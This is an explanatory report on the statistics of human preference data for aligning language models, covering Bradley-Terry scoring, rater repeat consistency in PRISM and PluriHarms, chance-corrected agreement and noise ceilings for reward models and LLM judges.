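# Do preference rankings used to align AI systems capture signal or noise?

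## How human comparisons become a ranking

A preference ranking orders AI answers, or whole AI systems, using human judgments of the form "answer A is better than answer B". Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use these judgments to compare finished models, often on public leaderboards, and to train models to give the sort of answer that people pick. Such training is a large part of alignment, the effort to bring an AI system's behaviour into line with what people want. A statistical calculation turns the individual choices into scores, though some of the choices are careless and many are between answers of nearly equal merit. The scores always produce an order, so one has to check separately whether fresh data would give the same order and whether that order reflects what people value in an answer.

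### From the rater's screen to the data

In each comparison, one rater reads a prompt (the question or instruction that a user gives to a model) and two answers to it, then picks the better answer. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reproduces the guidelines for one collection of such comparisons, in which 16 raters judged long research reports. Raters see the query at the top of the page and two reports side by side below it, with the neutral labels "Report 1" and "Report 2". They must click one of two buttons, one per report, and type their main reason in a short text field. The researchers used these reasons for audits but not for training. They also named four dimensions of quality but set no weights among them, because they wanted to capture how people weigh the dimensions against each other.

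Most of the detail of a comparison is lost when it enters a data set, which keeps only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Because the rating page has no button for a tie, a rater who sees no difference still has to pick an answer, and the data set records that arbitrary choice the same way as a firm judgment. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the usual reason for accepting such a limited record, which is that people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign scores on a consistent scale.

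Preference data can contain several kinds of label. Among the test sets that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists, some use one person's choice, some use a majority vote, and one uses the number of upvotes that replies received on social media. A three-to-two vote produces the same label as a five-to-none vote. *RightDiff* (2026) draws on about 109,000 public pairs, which combine human judgments from the HelpSteer3 collection with pairs of computer programs, one working and one with a deliberately inserted bug. No one compared the programs to produce those labels. Users of preference data should therefore first find out who or what produced each label.

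### Few items with many votes, many answers with one

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares the two uses of human preferences. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, each model is treated as a player and each vote as a match. The aim is to give each model one score. The paper cites 2024 figures of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model, since each comparison involves two models.

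In training, the players are the answers themselves. Each answer is usually compared with one other answer, once, so N answers yield about N/2 comparisons. The data sets can still be large. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) started from 160,800 pairs in a public collection that Anthropic released for research on helpful and harmless answers. Some researchers do pay for repeated judgments. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set on whether AI assistants leak personal information, two to six people judged each training prompt, but the average was only 2.47.

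Large laboratories still use human preference data to build their models. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), last updated in July, lists "human-preference data" among the material for post-training (the stage after a model has learned to predict text) of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't state whether people or an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) made the choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model does describe paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection", and Anthropic repeated that statement in September for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither company's training summary gives the number of comparisons or the rate at which raters agreed,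 so outsiders have to study the noise in public data instead.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all of these rankings, and much of the training, rest on one formula. Each item has a single score, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a and b have equal scores, the probability that a is preferred is one half. As a's score rises above b's, the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote about chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952.

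The formula is easier to understand in odds. The odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 1.5 to 1 (60% of the time) and B beats C at the same odds, the formula predicts that A beats C at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A leaderboard can therefore rank two models that have rarely been compared directly. This relies on a strong assumption about people's choices, which may not hold in practice.

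The scores are estimated by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable. A computer starts from arbitrary scores, calculates the probability of each observed outcome under the model, adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, and adjusts the scores until the sum stops rising. As Pukdee and colleagues remark, this fixes the scores only up to an added constant, because adding ten to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, and leaderboards pick an arbitrary anchor.

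Leaderboards also tend to report scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by 400 / ln 10, about 173.7, converts it to this scale. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points to winning 51.4%.

### Sixty wins in a hundred

Suppose raters compare model A with model B 100 times and choose A 60 times. With only two models, the fit finds the probability p of choosing A that makes 60 wins and 40 losses most likely, which is the p that maximizes 60 ln p + 40 ln(1 − p). This sum is −69.3 at p = 0.5, −67.3 at 0.6 and −69.6 at 0.7. The maximum is at 0.6, A's observed share of wins. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40) = 0.405, and multiplying it by 173.7 converts it to a lead of 70 Elo points.

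That lead is uncertain. If the same 100 comparisons were repeated with the same underlying preference, A might win 55 of them or 66. The standard error measures how much the gap typically varies across such repetitions, and the usual large-sample formula for it is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)). Here that is 1/√24 = 0.204, or about 35 Elo points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated gap, so it runs from about 1 point to about 140, which corresponds to win rates from 50.1% to 69%. If one of A's wins had gone the other way, the lead would be 63 points and the interval would run from −6 to 132, which includes a tie.

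Precision also depends on how lopsided the pair is. If A had won 95 of the 100 comparisons, its lead would be 511 points, but the standard error would be 80, because nearly all of the information comes from the five losses. Sun and colleagues similarly conclude from their error bounds that comparisons in training data give the most reliable estimates of score differences when the two answers are fairly close.

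### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

The same fit breaks down if every answer in a training set gets its own score. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite scores: however one splits the items into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. An answer that won its only comparison violates this condition, and the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows toward infinity. There are also too few comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite a lower limit that grows like N log N for recovering N scores from random comparisons. Ignoring the constant factor, 1,000 answers would need about 6,900 comparisons, but a typical training set supplies 500.

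Developers get around this with a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They train it so that the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to its scores, gives the chosen answers a high probability of winning. As Sun and colleagues recount, Springall showed in 1973 how to compute an item's score from its measurable features, much as an analyst might rate a new sports team by its line-up before its first match. Answers with similar features get similar scores, so a choice about one affects the scores of the others. A reward model therefore has to average choices across many different pairs, because it cannot average within a single pair. Only the order of the scores matters for picking the best of several answers, so Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model can be useful even if it gets the probabilities wrong.

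Developers then use a reward model to train a language model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey by two independent researchers, describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. In the last step, they subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. A setting called β controls the size of the penalty.

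Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In the best attainable model under the penalised objective, an answer's reward equals β times the rise in its log-probability since the start of training, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels between two answers to the same prompt, so DPO can use β times the rise as each answer's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 2. The score gap is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of winning. DPO still assumes that every answer has one score, and any fault in the comparisons passes directly into the language model, with no reward model that someone could inspect first.

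### Signal, and five ways in which an order can mislead

Signal is the part of a ranking that would reappear if someone collected new comparisons from the same population, and that reflects what the raters prefer. A ranking can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, one that sorted models only by the length of their answers might come out the same every month.

Five things can make a ranking misleading. More data reliably reduces sampling noise and averages out the random part of rater inconsistency. It does not remove heterogeneity, a poorly fitting model, or the influence of a side feature, though it can make some of these easier to detect.

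Sampling noise arises because the number of comparisons is finite. It falls with the square root of that number, so halving the noise takes four times as many comparisons. With the same 60% share, the interval around the 70-point lead narrows to between 36 and 105 points at 400 comparisons, and to between 63 and 77 at 10,000. A true lead of only 10 points needs about 4,600 direct comparisons before the interval would typically exclude a tie. Sampling noise also affects the labels in training data. If 60% of raters would favour one answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and one rater judges each pair, about 400 labels will match the minority preference.

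Rater inconsistency means that one person gives different answers to the same or an equivalent question. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. This is plausible and has support in psychology, but they do not measure it in raters. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards one half. If raters would choose A 70% of the time but choose at random a fifth of the time, A wins 66%, and its rating lead drops from 147 points to 115. With enough votes, the order of the models stays the same. Habits do more harm because collecting more votes does not correct them. For example, if raters favour the answer on the left when in doubt, the model that appears there more often gains an advantage unless the collector shuffles the sides.

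Heterogeneity means stable differences in preference between people or between tasks. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the raters may all lean slightly towards A, or sixty may always choose A and forty always choose B. A gets the same score in both cases. Sun and colleagues point out that the papers which brought the Bradley-Terry model into language-model training did not specify what the model's randomness represents. A larger sample of the same people gives a more precise estimate of the 60% but does not remove the split between them.

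A model can fail to fit even when every count is accurate and every rater is careful. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 of 100 comparisons. Each item then wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. The fitted scores depend only on the win totals and how often each pair was compared, so all three items tie exactly, although no pair is tied. Raheja and Pochhi count such cycles among the ways human preferences violate the model in practice. More data would shrink the error bars around the tied scores but leave the tie in place.

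The last factor is side features, such as length, formatting or a flattering tone, that influence the choice but are not what the collector meant to measure. Collecting more data makes this worse because it adds confidence in the wrong order. When people construct the pairs, they can sometimes remove these cues beforehand. For instance, telltale comments about errors were removed from the buggy programs in the *RightDiff* pool so that a reward model could not learn the preference from style. This is not possible with ordinary human comparisons, because a rater who picked the longer answer may have liked its content, its length or both, and only the choice is recorded.

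## Testing whether raters repeat their own judgments

Testing whether raters are consistent requires asking them again, because a data set with one choice per pair doesn't record what the same person would have chosen on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that this check should come before any decision about how to combine raters' answers, because no pooling method can recover a preference that a rater never had. They adapt four tests from survey research and psychology, all based on the idea that a person with a real preference will express it again when asked an equivalent question.

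### Four ways to ask the same rater again

The simplest test is to show raters some pairs a second time and count how often their two answers match. The share of matches is called repeat agreement. A rater who picks at random between two answers will match half the time, so the baseline is 50%. Raters can't be expected to give exactly the same score twice on a scale from 0 to 100, so Ghafouri and colleagues count two scores as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. Raters who recognise a pair may copy their earlier answer, which would inflate repeat agreement, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between the two showings and using separate sessions where possible.

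The second showing can also reword the question without changing its substance. For example, "Is this response helpful?" can become "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be a fair test, because completeness is a new criterion and a rater may properly answer the two questions differently. The same applies when the collector rewords the prompt that people judge. Someone has to write these variants by hand and check that the meaning hasn't changed, so the test takes longer to prepare than exact repetition.

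When raters judge the same pair twice, swapping the two answers the second time reveals whether they are choosing by position. Suppose a rater has a firm view on 70% of pairs and picks the left-hand answer on the rest. Their two rounds of judgments will match on 100% of pairs if the layout stays the same, but on only 70% if the answers swap sides.

The collector can also test one value with several different questions. For example, a rater might see four prompts that each ask an assistant for its opinion of a politician, and choose each time between an answer that takes a side and one that declines. A rater who thinks assistants should stay neutral will mostly choose the answers that decline. Choices that follow no pattern suggest that the rater has no settled position. This is weaker evidence than a changed answer to a repeated question, because the prompts differ and the rater may have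 had a reason to treat one of them differently.

None of these tests detects a rater who always picks the longer answer, or one who consistently interprets the question in an unusual way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three people for whom "helpful" means informative, emotionally supportive and actionable respectively. Each could score perfectly on every test above, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values. Specialists in psychological measurement call this problem measurement non-invariance. To find it, a data collector can interview raters about how they read the criteria, or compare how different groups of raters respond to the same items.

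### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, the political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave answers almost unrelated to their earlier ones when interviewers later asked them the same policy question again. He concluded that these people had no opinion but had answered anyway, and he called such answers non-attitudes. Later researchers attributed them to a wish to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also found that the distribution of answers shifts sharply when a questionnaire offers a "don't know" option, which a rating page with two buttons and no tie lacks.

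The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different cause in 1995. He argued that people often have some basis for a preference, but form it when asked, from whatever seems relevant at that moment. Some of the evidence came from earlier experiments. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971 that people may choose one option over another yet assign the other a higher value. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently between two health programmes depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. The political scientist John Zaller later proposed that people hold a range of considerations about an issue and answer from the few that come to mind.

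Raters who lean towards one answer but choose inconsistently should be treated differently from raters who have no lean. On Zaller's account, a rater who would choose answer A on seven days out of ten does lean towards A, and asking enough times would show it. Repetition cannot reveal a lean in a rater who has none. When raters construct their preferences as they answer, a particular wording can also bring the same consideration to everyone's mind, and more votes on that wording will only confirm its effect.

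### Accidental repeats in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues did not have a large data set with planned repeats, so they searched two public collections for accidental ones. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100 that raters could not see. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100, and no one saw a prompt twice. The researchers used a program to find prompts with closely similar meanings that the same person had rated, then flagged every pair whose scores differed by 15 points or more.

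By this count, 19.9% of the candidate pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both figures overstate how often raters contradict themselves. Of the 136 flagged pairs in PRISM, 135 shared a prompt but only 65 also shared the answer. The rest may only show that a rater liked one answer better than another. An appendix to the paper gives a PRISM rate of 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The paper does not reconcile the two PRISM rates. The larger pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM's opening screens, with up to four answers each, could alone supply about 48,000 such pairs.

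The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart, 35 on average. The researchers sorted these by hand, asking among other things whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the exchange. They classed 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes. In one of them, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. In one of these, a person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be read as balanced or evasive. Four cases (9%) were measurement artefacts, in which the rater seemed confused about the task. In one, a model repeated a user's message word for word and received 47 and 1. Only one case looked like a real but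 unsettled view, with the rater giving 63 and 85 to a model that agreed with a statement about people who lead insurrections.

The table shows how Ghafouri and colleagues' categories fall across kinds of content.

| Kind of exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
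| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political content | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern is neat partly because the researchers used the type of content to help assign the categories. They concede that other people might sort the borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. More importantly, they examined only the identical repeats that raters scored differently. Without the number that raters scored alike, the 44 cases do not show how often raters are inconsistent.

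Raters may have given some of these repeat scores at the same time. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, the rater sees two answers from the same model side by side. If the model writes the same text twice, the rater scores two identical answers on one screen. That probably explains why a reply to a thank-you message, in the middle of a conversation about investing, received both 100 and 50. Four of the nine PRISM examples in the paper include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the slider, so a few raters may have moved one slider and left the other alone.

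### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

The 673 candidate pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that in four of these pairs, the two prompts ask for different things. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares pupils' grades, and the second asks what personal details the school keeps. The researchers expected raters to find the second more harmful. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 flagged cases the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful. In 31 cases, the rater scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

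The other three pairs of prompts are a fairer test, because the researchers judged that only the wording differed. Of 281 pairs of scores, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two prompts that both asked how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety systems. The first asked how to do it by overriding the boron controls and ignoring alarms, and the second by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

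The averages suggest two kinds of inconsistency. Two prompts about reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses averaged 48.2 and 49.3, although 22% of raters moved by more than 30 points between them. Individual raters moved in both directions, so their changes cancel out in a large group. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7, and adding raters would not remove that shift. It may be purely an effect of wording, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or some raters may have read "maximize reactor power output" as a question about efficiency. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In the team's follow-up survey, two of the 15 participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more between equivalent versions.

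These figures are all for scores, but most preference training uses choices. A rater who scores two answers 60 and 40 in one session and 80 and 60 in the next has shifted each score by 20 points but would still pick the same answer. When two answers are close, a shift of three points can reverse the choice. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly because researchers can convert scores into rankings afterwards, though they acknowledge that scoring takes more effort than choosing and makes each person's ratings somewhat noisier. The reversals Lichtenstein and Slovic found also suggest that rankings derived from scores may not match the choices the same people would make directly.

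### Whether inconsistent raters lean one way

Inconsistent raters do more harm if their ratings also lean the same way. Nobody in PluriHarms had rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency indirectly. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance of that rater's scores on randomly drawn prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as they do across unrelated prompts. They took a low ratio as a sign of settled views.

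Raters with a ratio above the median gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than raters below it. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not random scatter around a shared average, because less consistent raters also tended to judge more leniently. Age, education, politics and the other traits they tested explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so people collecting ratings could not use those traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

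The 13 points may reflect a difference in standards and have little to do with carelessness. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts on the same subjects that range from benign to plainly harmful, most of them ambiguous, so a careful rater should give varied scores within a theme. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm will have a low ratio and a high average. The ratio may therefore separate people who react to the topic from people who weigh the request.

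Ghafouri and colleagues also report in the main text that filtering out the raters with high ratios flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation described in the appendix, they repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. But a data collector would filter in only one direction, so on these numbers 11% is the better estimate of how often filtering changes the verdict.

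### Objections and replies

The most familiar objection is that random errors cancel when enough people vote. The researchers reply mainly with the 13-point gap, but for the reason just given, that reply is not strong. The drop in the average for the reactor prompts is better evidence, although it comes from one pair of prompts. A related objection is that modellers could describe noise in more detail in the reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this could work if the model represented systematic effects such as wording as well as random slips. Repeated and reworded items would make those effects much easier to estimate, so modellers would still need to collect such items.

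Inattention probably accounts for part of the inconsistency, but the available data don't show how much. The researchers counter that Li and colleagues had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters handled unambiguous prompts sensibly but still gave scores 100 points apart on reworded ones. However, a rater who passes a check can still lapse somewhere among 150 prompts, and one lapse is enough to produce a 100 and a 0. The researchers themselves attribute the four artefacts in PRISM to someone not reading the answer or misunderstanding the task.

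Models trained on human preferences nevertheless work well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues offer three possible reasons without choosing among them: the faults may not matter in ordinary use, models may learn sound patterns from noisy labels, or the human evaluations that show this success may share the faults of the training data. Their study cannot settle the question because they did not retrain a reward model with inconsistent raters removed.

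### A design with 200 repeated pairs

A planned test avoids most of these problems and costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that if five raters each judge 2,000 items at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. For an overall estimate, 200 repeats are enough. The collector picks them at random from pairs that raters have already judged, shows them to the same raters in a later session, and swaps the order of the two responses in half of them.

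Suppose raters give the same answer on 150 of the 200 repeated pairs, so repeat agreement is 75%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 points, so the 95% interval is 75% plus or minus 6 points, from 69% to 81%. The formula assumes 200 independent repeats. If they all come from five people, the true margin is wider, because raters differ from one another. The comparison between the 100 swapped pairs and the 100 unswapped ones has a margin of about 12 points, so it will reveal only a strong habit of favouring one side.

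Two different kinds of rater can repeat their own judgments 75% of the time. One has a view on every pair but slips 15% of the time, whichever pair it is, and so matches on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of pairs. The other has a firm view on half the pairs and guesses on the rest, where the answers match half the time. The noise ceiling, the highest accuracy that any predictor can reach, is about 85% for the rater who slips and 75% for the one who guesses. Showing each pair three times does not distinguish them, because all three answers would agree on 62.5% of pairs in either case. With four showings, the answers would split two against two on about 9% of pairs for the rater who slips and about 19% for the one who guesses.

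A cheaper way to tell careless rating from a lack of preference is to look at which pairs produced the mismatches. Mismatches that cluster on greetings or nearly identical answers suggest that people have no preference there, and the collector can drop those pairs or add a "cannot judge" button. Including a few pairs with one obviously bad answer also helps, because a rater who changes their choice on those was probably not reading.

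Judging individual raters takes far more repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest at least 15 to 20 per person. With 20, a rule that removes anyone whose repeat agreement is 60% or lower would wrongly remove one in ten of the raters whose true agreement is 75%, and would keep 13% of those who click at random. With 100 repeats per rater, the number provided by the 5% in their costing, the same rule would keep about 2% of the random clickers and remove almost none of the 75% raters. Ghafouri and colleagues advise reviewing flagged raters by hand before excluding anyone. Given the 13-point gap in PluriHarms, the collector should also compute the ranking with and without the flagged raters, in case the filter removes a point of view along with the noise.

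## Measuring agreement between raters

Measuring whether raters agree with one another requires pairs of responses that at least two people have judged independently. Repeat judgments by the same rater show only whether that rater is consistent. The rate of agreement between raters limits how accurate a reward model or LLM judge can appear when scored against human choices, and researchers often miscalculate that limit.

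### Raw agreement and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs of answers on which two raters make the same choice. If two raters judge the same 200 pairs and make the same choice on 125, their raw agreement is 62.5%. With three votes per pair, raw agreement is the average over every combination of two raters. A two-to-one vote counts as one third, because only one of the three combinations agrees.

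Some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall habits but chose without regard to the content:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If both raters in the example pick the left-hand answer half the time, they match by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of pairs, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.25. When a collector randomizes which answer appears on the left and offers no tie button, chance agreement stays near 50% and kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one.

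Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recommend Fleiss' kappa when a larger group judges every item and Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different items, as is usual with preference data. Alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the votes were shuffled randomly among the pairs. For the 200 pairs above, with 400 votes evenly divided between left and right, that is 1 − 0.375/0.501, or 0.25 again. Alpha also works when some votes are missing, and on a rating scale it can count a small difference between ratings as less disagreement than a large one.

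Raw agreement misleads when one label is much more common than the other. Kraus and Kroll compared two programs that screen questions for a workplace chatbot, using 7,795 questions from the PRISM collection. The programs gave the same label to 87% of the questions, but kappa was 0.094. One program flagged 87 questions and the other flagged 1,052, so they would have matched on 86% by chance because both left most questions unflagged. Kraus and Kroll therefore advise against reporting percentage agreement. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how assistants use remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but kappa was slightly below zero. When raters choose between two options whose sides are shuffled, though, raw agreement and kappa carry the same information, and raw agreement is easier to turn into a limit on accuracy.

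High agreement doesn't show that raters measured the right thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a television violence study in which researchers pursued agreement so intently that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A guideline such as "choose the answer with more sources" could similarly raise agreement by replacing raters' preferences with the data collector's rule.

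### The noise ceiling

Suppose that for every pair the raters generally prefer one of the answers, and that each rater picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both pick the preferred answer, which has probability q², or if both pick the other one, which has probability (1 − q)². So

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. If agreement is 62.5%, the square root is √0.25 = 0.5 and q is 75%.

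A perfect predictor, which always names the generally preferred answer, would match a single rater's choices only 75% of the time, because a quarter of those choices differ from the group's preference. It would match the majority of three raters 84% of the time. That is the probability that at least two of the three pick the preferred answer, q³ + 3q²(1 − q), where q = 0.75 is the chance that one rater does. It would match a majority of five 90% of the time.

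Any error in the measured agreement rate carries over to the estimate. With 200 pairs and two raters, the 95% interval around an agreement rate of 62.5% runs from about 56% to 69%, so the ceiling on accuracy against single labels could be anywhere from 67% to 81%.

Many papers treat the agreement rate itself as the ceiling. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, 16 experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which the paper calls a practical upper bound. Its system reached 65.7%, which the paper describes as closing most of the gap. By the formula, 71.4% agreement implies q of about 83%, so the remaining gap could be 17 points instead of six. It could be even larger if the test labels are majority votes of three experts.

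*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional work, is open to a similar misreading. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, "only 5% below". A fairer comparison is between g, how often the grader matches the general preference, and q, how often a typical expert does. The grader agrees with an expert when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.66 = gq + (1 − g)(1 − q). With q at 82%, g is about 75%. The grader is thus about seven points behind a typical expert, and both are well short of perfect. These figures are approximate because GDPval's graders could also call a tie.

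*TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, applies the correction. With three possible labels, the formula becomes q² + (1 − q)²/2, and 71.7% agreement between raters gives a q of 83.9%. The paper's model matched human labels 60.3% of the time, which corresponds to matching the underlying preference 68.9% of the time. As a check, the paper predicts how often all three raters agree and compares the result with the observed 59.0%. The check is weak because 71.7% agreement between pairs of raters already means that all three must agree at least 57.5% of the time.

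A related mistake is to conclude that a model is a better judge than human experts because it agrees with their average rating more than they agree with each other. Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks, so a model can show this higher agreement without being a better judge. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which studies emotional support from chatbots, compared LLM judges with the mean of two experts' ratings and warns against this conclusion.

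### When some pairs are harder than others

The derivation assumed that every pair is equally difficult. Real collections mix pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong with pairs whose answers differ by only a few words. The table shows three collections in which two raters agree exactly 62.5% of the time.

| How raters divide on the pairs | Three raters unanimous | Four raters split 2–2 | Ceiling against one label | Ceiling against majority of three |
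|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 25 on every pair | 44% | 21% | 75% | 84% |
| 85 to 15 on half, 50 to 50 on half | 44% | 23% | 68% | 72% |
| 100 to 0 on a quarter, 50 to 50 on the rest | 44% | 28% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

In the last row, the ceiling equals the agreement rate, and extra votes don't raise it because three quarters of the pairs have no preferred answer. In general, the ceiling against single labels lies between the agreement rate and the q from the formula. For the research reports, that range is 71% to 83%. As with repeated showings to one rater, three votes per pair can't narrow the range, but four or more votes on a subset of pairs can.

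Researchers who do collect more votes sometimes count them in a way that inflates the ceiling. In *TASTE* (2026), a data set of AI-generated graphic designs, five designers judged each pair. The paper's first ceiling, 74.1%, is the average share of the five votes that went to the winning side. But each designer's own vote helped decide which side won. Five people clicking at random would score 69%, since the larger side of five votes always has at least three. A score of 74.1% implies that two designers agreed on only 54% to 61% of pairs. *TASTE* also warns that a model scoring above 78% has probably seen the test data. If all pairs were equally hard, however, a perfect predictor would match the majority of five about 82% of the time, so a score of 80% would not prove this.

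Choosing the easy pairs after the vote has a similar effect. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) examined a collection in which 15 listeners judged each pair of synthetic voice clips from four commercial systems. On the pairs with a clear majority, 76.4% of individual listeners sided with it. When the researchers split the 15 listeners at random into two halves, the halves' majorities agreed 53% of the time. Some pairs had a clear majority by luck, and a second group of listeners did not reproduce it. On an older collection with more audible flaws, the figures were 88.7% and 81%. Anyone with six or more votes per pair can run this split-half test.

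### Separating noise from real disagreement

A low agreement rate can mean that raters are careless or that they want different things. Kraus and Kroll call the first noise and the second signal, although this report uses "heterogeneity" for the second. They sort tasks by how much disagreement to expect. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is error. Classifying an image leaves some room for doubt. Judging whether a remark is sexist draws on the rater's own beliefs, and they advise keeping the disagreement in such tasks.

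The sorting shows a collector what to expect from a task, but it doesn't separate signal from noise in a given data set's disagreement. For example, Kraus and Kroll asked 80 people whether 50 questions called for a subjective or value-based answer, and alpha was 0.21. The two screening programs had disagreed on all 50 questions, so the questions were probably harder than average. Each person saw ten questions and no question twice, so carelessness lowered alpha by an unknown amount.

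Repeat agreement is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair twice. If all raters had the same probability of choosing the first answer in each pair and differed only by chance, they would agree with themselves as often as with each other, however hard the pairs were. Any excess of repeat agreement over agreement between raters therefore comes from stable differences between people. For each pair, the excess is twice the variance of the raters' probabilities of choosing the first answer.

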